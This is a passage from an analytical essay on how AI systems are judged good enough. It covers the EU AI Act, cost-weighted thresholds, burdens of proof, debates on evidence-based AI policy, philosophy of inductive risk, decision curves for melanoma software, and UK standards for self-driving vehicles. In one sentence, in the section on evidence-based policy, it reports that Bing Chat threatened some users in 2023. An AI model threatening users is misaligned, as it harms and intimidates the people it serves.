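European law now requires companies to make this kind of judgement. Article 15 of the AI Act says that high-risk systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, but it gives no number. High-risk systems include many used in education, policing and public services, as well as some medical devices. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that European product laws usually state the result a product must achieve and leave the technical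 details to standards, whose writers tend to avoid hard moral questions.

The decision therefore falls mainly to the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. Most providers may assess their own systems. A provider of melanoma software has to decide whether the software must reach the required level on every metric or only some, and for every group of patients. It also has to decide how to handle uncertainty. If the software's measured recall is 92%, with a margin of error from 87% to 96%, a provider that requires 90% must decide whether to accept the software even though its true recall could be below 90%.

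The right level also depends on what the software will do. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues imagine a hospital where dermatologists examine high-risk patients every year. Software that replaced those examinations would need to perform better than the dermatologists, but software that only helped family doctors decide whom to refer could perform less well and still be useful. If the software does something nobody did before, there is no existing performance to compare it with, so the provider has to decide directly how much harm is acceptable.

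The provider doesn't have complete freedom, because it must justify its metrics and report the system's accuracy for relevant groups of people. Some systems need approval from an outside body, and national authorities can impose fines of up to €15 million. But an inspector who thinks the required level was too low has no official figure to cite. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues think no single figure could work for so many different uses, and recommend that providers document their reasons for the level they choose.

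They are probably right about the single figure, but documentation doesn't remove the provider's incentive to set the level too low. Under the cost rule, a system should be accepted only if the probability that it is good enough is at least the harm from a wrongful acceptance divided by the sum of that harm and the harm from a wrongful rejection. If wrongly accepting a system is 19 times as bad for society as wrongly rejecting it, the threshold is 19/(19 + 1), or 95%. If the provider expects to bear only four of those 19 units of harm, through lawsuits and a damaged reputation, its own threshold is 4/(4 + 1), or 80%. A provider could therefore follow the rule honestly and still sell systems that society would have good reason to reject.

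### When nobody can prove their case

Sometimes the evidence is too weak to show whether a system is good enough. The outcome then depends on who has the burden of proof. Suppose a health service wants software that finds at least 90% of melanomas, tests a product on 100 melanomas, and uses the usual 5% significance level.

If the developer has to prove that recall is above 90%, the software must find at least 96 melanomas. Finding 95 isn't enough, because software with a true recall of exactly 90% would do that well or better almost 6% of the time. If a regulator has to prove that recall is below 90%, the software must find no more than 84. With any result from 85 to 95, neither can prove its case. Software that finds 88 melanomas would therefore be kept off the market if the developer has the burden of proof, but allowed on the market if the regulator has it.

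Testing on 1,000 melanomas would shrink the undecided range to roughly 88% to 92%, but no test would eliminate it. In the meantime, patients either have the software or they don't. Keeping it off the market risks withholding something that works, and allowing it risks missed cancers. A rule for what to do until better evidence arrives is therefore a judgement about which error is worse, even if the people who wrote it consider it procedural.

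Courts have made such judgements for centuries. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If we take this to mean that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict only if the probability of guilt is at least 10/11, or about 91%. In most civil cases, where the two kinds of error seem about equally bad, English courts require only that a claim is more likely true than not.

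Defaults can also be built into scientific assumptions. In the dioxin study, rats on the lowest dose did not have significantly more tumours than rats that received none. Either small doses are safe or the study was too small to detect the harm. Each group had only about 50 female rats, too few to detect an increase of one tumour per 100 rats, and an increase that small could still harm many people in a population of millions. Larger studies are expensive, since even a two-year study of 200 rats costs about $3 million. Regulators therefore had to assume either that there is a safe dose or that the risk shrinks with the dose but never disappears. According to Douglas, countries that assumed a safe dose allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries such as the United States that did not.

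Under IEEE's condition of effectiveness, too, a system fails by default unless there is sound evidence in its favour. This rule is sensible if wrongly adopting a system is worse than wrongly refusing one. But refusing AI also has downsides, as IEEE warned. In a court where judges are slow and inconsistent, waiting for better evidence may harm more defendants than adopting a tool that turns out to be mediocre. People who disagree about which mistake is worse could accept all four of IEEE's conditions and still disagree about whether to use an untested system.

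Whichever error is worse, there is a reason to put the burden of proof on developers. They know the most about their systems, can test them most cheaply, and are more likely to run the tests if they can't sell the product without them. Safety cases, which AI developers have borrowed from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, put the burden on the developer in this way. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For example, a developer might argue that a model can't help anyone build a weapon, or that it can but its safeguards would prevent this. A reviewer can check each piece of evidence, but someone still has to decide how safe is safe enough. If the reviewer works for the developer, the company that would lose money from a delay is making that judgement.

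### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Governments face the same question when they decide whether to regulate AI at all. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that the risks used to justify "highly committal" policies should meet a high standard of evidence. They proposed that researchers and policymakers classify the risks, study how much AI adds to each, list the possible policies, and work out which circumstances each would suit. They returned to the subject in *Science* in 2025, with three new co-authors.

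Others have taken similar positions. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047, he said the state's approach should be based on "empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should go beyond existing regulation only when they understand what risks AI adds to those of ordinary computers. Arvind Narayanan, one of Bommasani's co-authors, and Sayash Kapoor wrote in their book *AI Snake Oil* that estimating the probability of a disaster from highly advanced AI is not meaningful, because there is no past data to check the estimates against.

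Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is serious for anyone who wants to apply the cost rule to policy, because the rule requires a probability. A doctor can check a melanoma score by seeing whether about 10% of the patients who score 10% have the disease. Nobody can run that check for a disaster that has never happened. But a government that can't estimate the probability still has to decide whether to regulate, and declining makes sense only if the danger is improbable enough or the rules are costly enough.

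Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that demanding too much evidence before acting can make the evidence harder to get. They argue that the existing evidence is biased, because companies choose what to disclose and researchers tend to study what is easy to measure. For example, Microsoft never published a report explaining what had gone wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. A lack of past disasters may also be misleading. Nine successful launches helped persuade engineers to neglect safety warnings before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986.

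Casper and colleagues also point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more evidence as a way to delay regulation. They complain that five of the 2024 article's authors had company ties that the article did not mention. The authors later added a note saying that some of them had unlisted affiliations. Readers should know about such ties, but the ties don't show that the argument is wrong. A demand for strong evidence can be reasonable even if companies would benefit from it.

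The more useful part of the reply distinguishes two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, much as a food regulator might ban an ingredient. Process regulation limits how they do it, often by requiring them to keep records or disclose information, as with nutrition labels. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they think it is a reason to adopt process regulation sooner, because that would produce the missing evidence. They list 15 measures, including registering advanced systems with the government, reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count, the EU had adopted most of these by February 2025 and the United States only one, a government institute for AI.

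They expect two objections. One is that the paperwork would be a burden. They reply that the leading developers have already promised to do much of it. The other is that process regulation would lead to stricter laws. They answer that this would happen only if the new information persuaded policymakers, and that a democracy shouldn't protect itself from information.

The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Bommasani and his co-authors ask for strong evidence when a policy is highly committal, because that is when a mistaken policy would do the most harm. Casper and colleagues ask for little evidence when a policy imposes little burden. Both positions follow from the cost rule if we treat a needless regulation as a false positive and a missing one as a false negative. If a regulation would do only a thousandth as much harm when needless as it would prevent when needed, it is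 worth adopting even when the probability of danger is only about 0.1%.

The size of those costs remains in dispute. Casper and colleagues compare the cost of registering AI systems, which they call practically negligible, with all the risks that AI poses to society. This comparison makes the case look easier than it is, because registration helps only if officials learn something from it and act in time, so only part of the total harm belongs in the calculation. Evidence from registers in other industries could show how often that happens, but it could not show how much inconvenience to developers a given reduction in risk is worth.

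## Reporting the evidence and leaving the verdict to others

Someone who declares an AI system good enough has to judge how bad its errors are. An assessor could try to avoid this judgement by reporting only what the tests found and how certain the findings are. A hospital, court or legislature would then decide what to do. This division of labour has democratic appeal because a health minister who weighs missed cancers against wasted appointments, unlike a software tester, answers to voters.

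### Probabilities instead of verdicts

Rudner had argued that scientists accept hypotheses and therefore have to judge, on moral grounds, how much evidence is enough. Jeffrey (1956) replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* that if accepting hypotheses requires such moral judgements, then it is not a scientist's job. In his view, scientists should work out how probable a hypothesis is and let other people act on that probability.

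His main example is a batch of polio vaccine. Tests on a sample make it probable, but not certain, that the whole batch is free of active virus. Most people would assume that the vaccine is for children, but a vet might want it for pet monkeys. The same probability could be high enough for the monkeys and too low for the children.

For example, suppose the batch has a 99% chance of being safe, and the vet thinks injecting a monkey with bad vaccine is 20 times as bad as leaving it unprotected. By the cost rule, she needs a probability of at least 20/21, or about 95%. Suppose a doctor thinks injecting a child with bad vaccine is 1,000 times as bad as leaving the child unprotected. He needs at least 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%, so the vet should use the batch and the doctor shouldn't.

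A scientist who only accepts or rejects the batch will therefore fail one of them. Jeffrey notes that always applying the strictest standard doesn't help, because everyone with less at stake then gets the wrong answer. The scientist can either tell both the probability or make a separate decision for each use. Scientific laws are an even harder case, because people rely on them for so many purposes that there is no single answer to how serious an error would be.

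Jeffrey admitted that his view faced "great difficulties". It needs a satisfactory theory of how far evidence supports a hypothesis, and such a theory would be hard to apply. It also doesn't match how scientists write, since physics textbooks present Maxwell's equations as laws without giving their probability. This last difficulty matters less for AI systems, whose testers already report error rates with margins of error.

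### Whether stating a probability is a verdict too

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who says a batch has a 99% chance of being safe is accepting the hypothesis that its chance of being safe is 99%. That hypothesis could also be wrong, so the scientist still has to decide whether the evidence for it is strong enough. The same objection applies if the scientist instead reports how probable it is that the probability is 99%. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered the objection one of the strongest against his view.

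According to Hicks and colleagues, someone who estimates a probability chooses how many ways the estimate might be wrong to consider, and how precisely to state it. A tester who has time to check the data for only some possible faults has to decide when to stop.

The philosopher Tobias Henschen defended Jeffrey in 2021 by arguing that this regress ends quickly in practice. A toxicologist can estimate the probability that a chemical is harmless, then the probability that her statistical assumptions hold and that the pathologists read the slides correctly. She can stop there without accepting any of these claims as true. If some growths are borderline, she can report one result counting them all as malignant and another counting them all as harmless. In the earlier example of 20 borderline growths, a hospital would learn that the software's recall was either 82% or 90%, depending on how those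 growths were labelled. This largely answers Douglas's complaint that decision-makers never hear about such judgements, provided that the laboratory has noted which growths were borderline.

Henschen also borrows Gerhard Schurz's idea that scientists can accept a hypothesis conditionally. Seismologists who think there is a 5% chance of an earthquake don't have to announce that a town is safe or unsafe. They can tell residents that they should leave if being caught at home in an earthquake would be at least 19 times as bad as leaving for nothing.

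Brown thinks, in *For Values in Science*, that these answers fail. One of his objections is that Henschen treats inductive risk as if it were only uncertainty. The chances of error at different stages may combine into one overall chance, but the consequences don't combine so easily, because a mistake in the laboratory may harm different people than a mistake in the final conclusion would. Brown adds that even conditional advice is a claim that could be wrong, since the seismologists' 5% might really be 1% or 10%.

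Brown's objection is weaker when assessors report the alternatives separately, because readers can then consider the consequences of each. But he also argues, drawing on work with Joyce Havstad, that the choices in a study are too numerous and complicated to pass on in full. A hospital could use two recall figures, but it could hardly use 500 versions of a test report, each based on a different combination of labels, exclusions and statistical methods.

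### Believing a claim and acting on it

In 1960, Isaac Levi agreed with Rudner that scientists accept hypotheses, but he distinguished accepting a claim as true from acting on it. Someone may believe a mushroom is safe and still not eat it. Levi held that only the decision to act requires a judgement about practical consequences, and that a scientist who only wants to find the truth doesn't have to make that judgement.

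Such a scientist still has to choose how much evidence to demand. Levi regarded this choice as a measure of her caution in searching for the truth. He also proposed that she suspend judgement when the evidence falls short. A toxicologist who fails to show that dioxin causes cancer would then not conclude that it is harmless, and regulators could still restrict it as a precaution.

Henschen's best example is the 2012 discovery of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle. Physicists demanded a signal so strong that chance alone would produce one only about once in 3.5 million tries. They had good technical reasons for this caution and did not have to compare the interests of manufacturers and patients. They had searched across many possible masses, which made a chance signal somewhere more likely, and a false discovery would have misdirected later research.

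The same caution has more obvious effects in toxicology, where manufacturers may benefit if scientists wait for strong evidence of harm. Henschen replies that caution can also work against manufacturers, because a scientist who demands strong evidence that a new drug does more good than harm may keep it off the market. Henschen also points out that regulators decide what to do while scientists suspend judgement.

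Brown objects that science matters to the public mainly through what scientists assert and others then take for granted, and much less through what they privately believe. He also counts Henschen's technical reasons as values. This objection seems hasty, since a wish not to waste other physicists' time is much less controversial than a view about how much cancer a factory should be allowed to cause.

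But Levi's distinction is little help to a body that certifies AI systems, because certifying a system is an action. A test laboratory can believe that melanoma software works without acting on that belief, but a certifier's pass may put the software on the market.

### Hedging until nobody can reasonably doubt it

Gregor Betz, another defender of the value-free ideal, thinks Jeffrey relied too much on probabilities. When scientists know too little to give a probability, they can say that an outcome is possible, give a range, or state what would follow from an assumption. In 2013, Betz proposed that scientists who advise governments should weaken their claims in these ways until the claims are beyond reasonable doubt, as well established as the fact that coal burns. Even "we do not know what this policy would do" can be a very well-supported statement. Elected politicians would then decide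 how much risk to take.

Betz takes as his model the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for the world's governments. The panel asks its authors to match their wording to what scientists know, from admitting that a process is poorly understood to giving a full set of probabilities. Dethier (2023) explains that the panel separates "likelihood" from "confidence" and often uses one to qualify the other. For example, it has expressed high confidence that the climate's sensitivity, the eventual warming if carbon dioxide doubles, is likely to be between 1.5°C and 4.5°C. Authors who write like this have partly answered Rudner, because they state both a probability and how well the evidence supports it. In interviews reported in Gundersen's *Value-Free yet Policy-Relevant?*, authors who had worked for the panel said they aimed to keep their advice value-free.

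Stephen John replied in 2015 that the panel's work does not vindicate the ideal. Before authors can hedge a claim, they have to decide what counts as evidence. The panel's 2007 report included a mistaken projection about melting Himalayan glaciers, taken from a source that had not been peer-reviewed. A stricter rule about sources would have prevented the mistake but also excluded some accurate information. John also questioned what Betz meant by "beyond reasonable doubt". Juries use that standard to declare people guilty without hedging, and they are sometimes wrong. If the standard tolerates some errors, someone has to decide how many, as Blackstone did.

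Hicks and colleagues think the difficulty is more general, because an assessor wants both to say true things and to avoid saying false ones. Saying more and hedging less serves the first aim but works against the second. Analysts can try several models to see how much the results vary, but they still have to choose which models to try and how many.

Suppose software finds 95 of 100 melanomas. At the usual 95% confidence level, its true recall is between about 89% and 98%. At the 99.9% level, it is between about 84% and 99%. A hospital that requires a recall of at least 85% could buy the software based on the first range but not the second. An assessor could report both ranges, but the hospital would then have to decide how much certainty it needs. The assessor could also report only that the software finds some melanomas. That is beyond reasonable doubt, but it would be almost useless to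 a hospital deciding whether to buy the software.

Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, concludes that advisers have to make value judgements for practical reasons, whatever form their reports take. For example, the climate panel uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66%. Authors who think a probability is between 60% and 70% have to decide whether to use the word, and they may reasonably ask what readers would do if the word turned out to be wrong.

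Betz could reply that those authors should report "between 60% and 70%". That would often be best, and a government can plan for a range. But there is no reason to think the most heavily hedged claim is always the best one to report. Brown argues that deciding how much certainty to trade for useful information requires non-epistemic values.

### An ideal scientist

Dressel, in *Inductive risk*, tests the argument on an imaginary scientist who knows all the available evidence, reasons without bias and cares more about advancing science than about anything else. She has to decide, for example, whether to use a certain model. The model may lead to true or false results, and each could have consequences for science and for the wider world. She chooses the option with the highest expected value:

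expected value = *T* × scientific value + (1 − *T*) × other value

Here *T* is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much weight an ideal scientist gives to science. If she sets it at 1, she ignores every consequence outside science and can still make a decision. Dressel concludes that uncertainty does not force her to use non-epistemic values. He grants that such values may have shaped the aims of her field, but once those aims are fixed, she doesn't need to consult those values again for each decision.

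He also concludes that she should sometimes use them. If two models would be equally good for science and one would also do more good outside it, choosing by rolling a die would waste a benefit that would not harm science. Dressel thinks such ties are fairly common, because scientists can rarely say that a probability is 38% rather than 37% or 39%, and in a new field they often can't tell which method will prove more useful. But if one model would be better for science, the ideal scientist should choose it, because putting science first is part of what makes her ideal.

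An AI assessor has a different job. A hospital pays for a test so that it can treat patients well, and it has no reason to want a tester who sets *T* at 1, even though Dressel's result shows that such value-free assessment is possible in principle.

Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, argue that inductive risk adds nothing to the familiar point that scientific knowledge is fallible. They argue that a significance threshold mainly helps researchers tell whether their data contain a real signal, and that scientists accept a theory only after many kinds of tests have ruled out other explanations. They also think that social values would make disagreements worse, because scientists can expect evidence to settle disputes about facts eventually but have no similar way to settle disputes about values. This is a strong defence of patience in science, but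 it is less helpful to a clinic that has to renew its software contract next month and has only one trial to go on.

### Decision curves

A graph can put much of Jeffrey's proposal into practice for AI systems. In 2006, the cancer researchers Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced decision curves, which plot how much good a medical test does for people who weigh its errors differently.

The calculation starts from the cost rule's threshold, *t* = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN). It follows that

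*t* / (1 − *t*) = C_FP / C_FN

so *t* / (1 − *t*) is how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed case. If *t* is 2%, the ratio is 1/49, meaning that 49 false alarms are as bad as one missed melanoma. The net benefit of a system is then

net benefit = TP/*n* − (FP/*n*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

where TP is the number of correct alarms, FP is the number of false alarms and *n* is the number of people tested. The formula counts the cases found and subtracts the false alarms, after converting them into the same unit.

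Most medical software gives each patient a probability. The assessor flags everyone whose probability is at least *t*, counts the correct and false alarms, and repeats this for each value of *t*. For the two melanoma systems, we have only one set of counts each. A finds 95 melanomas and raises 990 false alarms, while B finds 80 and raises 99. If we treat each system as a fixed rule, its counts stay the same for every *t*, and only the weight on false alarms changes. The table gives net benefit per 10,000 people, where flagging nobody always scores 0 and a score of 80 is as good as finding 80 melanomas with no false alarms.

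| *t* | False alarms as bad as one miss | System A | System B | Flag everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 199 | 90.0 | 79.5 | 50.3 |
| 1% | 99 | 85.0 | 79.0 | 0 |
| 2% | 49 | 74.8 | 78.0 | −102 |
| 5% | 19 | 42.9 | 74.8 | −421 |
| 10% | 9 | −15.0 | 69.0 | −1,000 |
| 50% | 1 | −895 | −19.0 | −9,800 |

The curves for A and B cross where *t* is about 1.7%, the earlier break-even point, where one miss is as bad as 59 false alarms. A is worse than flagging nobody when *t* is above 8.8%, and so is B when *t* is above 44.7%. Flagging everyone beats A only for someone who thinks a miss is worse than about 1,780 false alarms.

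Readers can use the curves without settling on an exact weight, since they only need to know whether their weight is above or below the point where the curves cross. Readers who accept every number in the table can still disagree about what to buy. Reporting the curves is a convenient form of conditional neutrality and gives readers more information than a single F1 score.

The graph is no use to someone who rejects such trade-offs. It also gives every false alarm the same weight, although a clinic that can cope with a hundred may be overwhelmed by a thousand. It doesn't show whom the errors affect unless the assessor draws separate curves for different groups.

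### Where the numbers run out

A decision curve lets readers choose how to weigh errors, but the assessor has already chosen the purpose, the patients and the labels. At the specialist clinic described earlier, for example, the curves for A and B would cross at about 15.6% instead of 1.7%, because melanoma is more common there.

Labels can matter as much. Suppose the laboratory labelled 20 borderline growths harmless, and A flagged 18 of them and B flagged four. If the laboratory had called them malignant, A would have found 113 melanomas with 972 false alarms, and B would have found 84 with 95. The curves would then cross at a *t* of about 3.2%. An assessor could follow Henschen's advice and publish both sets of curves. That would help most readers, but for someone whose *t* is 2%, B is better on one set of labels and A on the other. That reader couldn't choose until a doctor had judged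 how dangerous borderline growths are.

Eventually someone also has to say yes or no. A hospital board can choose its own *t*, preferably before it knows which product is cheaper. A judge deciding whether a hospital was negligent to use B has to decide how much care the hospital owed its patients. That decision binds both sides, and the judge can't give a range of answers for people with different values.

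Certifiers face the problem Jeffrey raised with his vaccine example. Approving A and rejecting B is right for a hospital whose *t* is 1% but wrong for one whose *t* is 5%. Approving both would let each hospital choose, but the certifier would still have to decide how poor a system could be and still pass. It could follow Jeffrey and certify only that the published curves are accurate, or issue separate certificates for separate uses. If the law requires a single pass or fail, the certifier has to apply one standard, either its own or someone else's, to hospitals and patients who would have chosen different ones.

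## Competence: who is skilled enough, and compared with whom

A hospital that buys certified melanoma software still needs someone to photograph the moles, set the threshold and read the scores. IEEE's second condition, competence, concerns these people. Regulators also apply the word to machines. British law compares self-driving vehicles with "careful and competent" human drivers. Tests can show a lot about both kinds of competence, but someone has to decide what counts as a pass and, for a car, which drivers it must match.

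### The case for accredited operators

In 2019, Economou complained that people who used AI in legal systems, unlike surgeons and pilots, had no standards of competence to meet. He called such standards "considerably overdue". His own company might benefit from a rule that kept out unskilled competitors, but his complaint was reasonable, since these tools can affect whether someone goes to prison.

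IEEE lists several kinds of evidence that could show competence, including certificates, years of experience and demonstrations of accuracy. Demonstrations of accuracy are better evidence than years of experience, because someone can do a job for a long time without doing it well.

Operators' own opinions of their skill are worse evidence than any of these. IEEE's example comes from the Legal Track of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), the US government's studies of document search. In 2011, TREC compared each team's estimate of its recall (the share of relevant documents it had found) with the recall that TREC measured, and found large discrepancies. One team thought it had found 81% of the relevant documents but had found only 56%. A court that required 75% recall and relied on the team's estimate would have accepted the search.

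Such a mistake is easy to make, because nobody can count the documents a search missed without reading everything it rejected. Searchers usually read a random sample of the rejects instead. Suppose a search flags 700 documents, of which 560 are relevant, and rejects 9,300, of which 440 are relevant. A sample of 100 rejects should contain about five relevant documents. A searcher who finds five will estimate that the search missed 465 and put its recall at 55%, close to the true 56%. If she finds only one, she will estimate that it missed 93 and put its recall at 86%. She would find one or none by chance about 5% of the time, and she could also find too few by interpreting "relevant" too narrowly. A skilled searcher would take a larger sample and report a margin of error.

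In *Strengthening the AI Operating Environment*, Hedin and Curtis explain that the TREC studies gave courts a reason to allow automated searches but did not show that every search would work well, so courts still want each one checked. Hedin and Curtis therefore want many more people to be able to run a "local validation", a test of how well a system worked on a particular occasion. They have helped to draft a model protocol for lawyers, with a commentary and a handbook on sampling.

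Accreditation matters less where people can run such checks. A lawyer who can sample the documents the other side rejected doesn't need to know who trained the searcher. Accreditation matters more when the results take years to appear, as they do for an official who uses risk scores to advise on parole.

### Searches that are good enough

Even a skilled searcher will usually miss some documents, and courts accept this because finding them all would cost too much. In American federal courts, Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets each side demand only what is "proportional to the needs of the case". Judges have to consider, among other things, the importance of the issues, the amount in dispute, the parties' resources and whether the expense outweighs the likely benefit.

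Suppose a company being sued has found 80% of the relevant documents in its files, and finding 90% would cost another $50,000. If one email would decide the case, and the search is as likely to find it as any other relevant document, the further search would reduce the chance of missing it from 20% to 10%. A judge might refuse to order that search for a supplier suing over an unpaid $60,000 invoice, but order it for a worker who claims $60,000 because the company fired her for her race.

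An expert can estimate what the extra search would cost and how many documents it would find, but cannot measure how much a better chance of proving discrimination is worth, or what share of that cost the company should pay to give the worker that chance. Calling a search "proportionate" therefore involves a judgement about how much to spend on finding the truth and who should bear the consequences of spending too little. Hedin and Curtis's protocol involves the same judgement, since they based its provisions on proportionality as well as on evidence.

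Most lawyers would accept that a small dispute doesn't justify an unlimited search, but those who usually sue companies will often disagree with those who usually defend them about where to stop. In court, at least, both sides can argue about it before a judge with the authority to decide. The TREC team's mistake would have undermined that decision, because a judge who wrongly believes a search found 81% can't sensibly decide whether finding more is worth the money.

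### Who certifies the certifiers?

If courts require accredited operators, someone has to decide whose accreditation counts. IEEE cites as a warning a 2016 report by science advisers to the Obama White House, which reviewed forensic methods such as matching bite marks to a suspect's teeth. The report cited studies by the American Board of Forensic Odontology, which certifies forensic dentists, and by others. In these studies, forensic dentists analysed marks inconsistently and disagreed even on whether a photograph contained enough evidence to tell if a mark was a human bite.

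Even agreement would not have shown that the method worked, because dentists who had learned the same faulty method could agree about every photograph and be wrong about all of them. To find out whether they can identify a biter, someone has to show them bite marks whose source is known and count their mistakes. Someone can test the certifier the same way, by checking whether the people it passes make fewer mistakes than the people it fails. This removes the need for an endless chain of bodies certifying one another.

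Such a test needs someone independent to run it. IEEE points out that courts have often admitted software for analysing DNA based on articles in which only developers or crime laboratories reported results. The test also needs correct answers, which are harder to establish for some tasks. In a document search, for example, a lawyer judges which documents are relevant, so a searcher's measured recall depends partly on whose judgement the tester uses.

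Even if a certifier knew exactly how skilled each candidate was, it would still have to choose a pass mark by weighing the harms of being too strict against those of being too lenient, as it would for software. A strict exam for officials who use risk scores might leave a rural court with nobody qualified to use them, while a lenient one would pass more people who misread the scores. The certifier can measure how often candidates at each level make mistakes, but not how many mistakes a court should tolerate.

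### Which human driver?

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* covers machines that replace their operators. The transport secretary may authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself "safely and legally" in specified places and conditions with nobody watching the road. The Act defines driving safely as driving "to an acceptably safe standard", which the transport secretary must explain in a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and Britain's roads safer than they would be without those vehicles.

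Whether an automated vehicle is safer than a human driver can depend on which human drivers it is compared with. Suppose human drivers have 100 serious crashes per billion miles, and that drunk, distracted or law-breaking drivers account for 10% of the miles and 40% of the crashes. The other drivers then have 60 crashes in 900 million miles, or about 67 per billion. An automated vehicle with 80 serious crashes per billion miles would have a crash rate 20% lower than that of all human drivers and 20% higher than that of drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding.

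The Law Commissions, which advise on reforming the law, had earlier consulted on three standards for automated vehicles: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver overall. According to the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), which contains the draft safety principles, everyone who replied agreed that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed beyond that. The Commissions recommended leaving the choice to the transport secretary.

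The draft sets the standard at careful and competent driving. Any comparison with human drivers should use British drivers who are "unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules". This excludes drunk drivers and people looking at their phones, but leaves room for disagreement about how skilled the driver should be. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a definition based on a driver good enough to begin training as a driving examiner. Most law-abiding motorists would presumably fall well short of that standard.

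British courts already judge people against this standard, as the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* notes. But a court applies it to one person's driving on one occasion, and doesn't need to know how often careful drivers crash. A second department document, also titled *Automated vehicles* (2026), summarises 80 responses to an earlier call for evidence. Some respondents said the standard was too low for machines that never get tired, and would mean accepting the current number of deaths. Others thought it was realistic. A few said it was not an objective measure.

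The Act would have allowed a higher standard. The department decided against one because nobody had defined it, because a draft international regulation uses the same "careful and competent" standard, and because delay would postpone the safety benefits. Whether a stricter standard would cause delay is a factual question, but the department's claim to have struck "an appropriate balance" between safety and early deployment is a value judgement, which it has stated openly and asked the public about.

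If a vehicle is safe enough, it may not matter which human driver it is compared with. The department cites research by Waymo, an American operator of driverless taxis, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles without a human driver. The department takes this as evidence that the vehicles are safer than an average driver. If the figure is right, they would also be safer than careful drivers, unless careful drivers crash at less than 15% of the average rate. But the figure comes from the United States, and the London Assembly Transport Committee said in *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) that it was not convinced that results from American cities would carry over to London's complex roads. San Francisco's former transport director had also questioned the operators' safety claims.

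### Judging a driver by its behaviour

The department considered and rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Crash rates vary between types of road, some police forces' records are unreliable, and there are too few self-driving vehicles in Britain to show whether they meet a target. If careful drivers kill someone once every 200 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 600 million miles without a death before anyone could be 95% confident that it was safer than those drivers.

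So the draft mostly describes behaviour. Its ten principles include obeying traffic laws, anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather and behaving predictably. Examiners can test much of this in simulations, on tracks and on roads before a vehicle goes on sale. The department believes that vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers will collectively be as safe as those drivers.

That belief needs evidence of its own, because behaviour in a test is a proxy for safety on the road. A short driving test works for people partly because someone who can handle a roundabout can almost certainly recognise a child in fancy dress, but an examiner can't assume the same of a machine. Some respondents also pointed out that self-driving vehicles may vary less than people do and so be consistently wrong in certain situations. A software fault could affect every car in a fleet and so endanger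 more people than one bad driver would.

### When the average improves

A safer average can hide a worse risk for some people. In this invented example, self-driving vehicles cut yearly deaths by 30%:

| Deaths per year | Human drivers | Self-driving vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| People in cars | 60 | 30 |
| Pedestrians | 25 | 18 |
| Cyclists | 15 | 22 |
| Total | 100 | 70 |

These vehicles would meet the Act's aim of making the roads safer overall, but seven more cyclists would die each year. In its draft principles, the department calls for "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", which seems to permit some increase. Elsewhere in the same document, it sets a stricter standard, that the overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group's safety. An official with the figures in the table would still need to know which standard to apply. If it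 were the first, she would also have to decide whether 30 fewer deaths in cars could justify seven more among cyclists.

Waymo's figures suggest that this conflict can be avoided. They show 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 82% fewer each for cyclists and motorcyclists. But some respondents feared the vehicles might fail to recognise wheelchair users or small children, and a comparison by type of road user could miss a higher risk to these groups. Of the 59 people and organisations who answered the question, 85% wanted a principle on equality and fairness, while some opponents said fairness had nothing to do with road safety. No disability group responded to the call for evidence.

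New kinds of harm raise a similar problem. The department accepts that self-driving vehicles may introduce different risks and that it would be unrealistic to expect no collisions. Suppose a fleet prevents 30 deaths but causes one that any attentive driver would have avoided. Someone who cares only about the total would keep the fleet running, while someone who takes "careful and competent" to describe how each vehicle should behave would say that the vehicle failed. The Act's two aims support both reactions. The transport secretary can suspend a vehicle that no longer passes the test, but the Act doesn't require suspension in every case.

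Some harms don't involve a crash. Government research found that drivers perform 66 roles, 21 of which are difficult to fulfil without a driver or attendant on board. One respondent described how, in the United States, two men stopped a driverless car and harassed the woman inside for several minutes. The department left passengers' wellbeing to other rules, so a vehicle could satisfy the safety principles and still look after its passengers much less well than a taxi driver would.

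### Who decides, and when

Parliament left most of these choices to the transport secretary, who has to consult businesses, road users and road safety groups before writing the statement. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the first version. Later revisions take effect after 40 days unless either House objects, so a future minister could change the standard with less scrutiny. The transport secretary also decides whether each type of vehicle meets the standard.

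Local authorities have a narrower role. The government issues permits for driverless passenger services, but in London it needs the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority. The London Assembly Transport Committee wants Transport for London to have the whole permitting power. The committee's members worry about congestion, wheelchair access and drivers' jobs as well as crashes, so the choice of decision-maker may affect which harms count.

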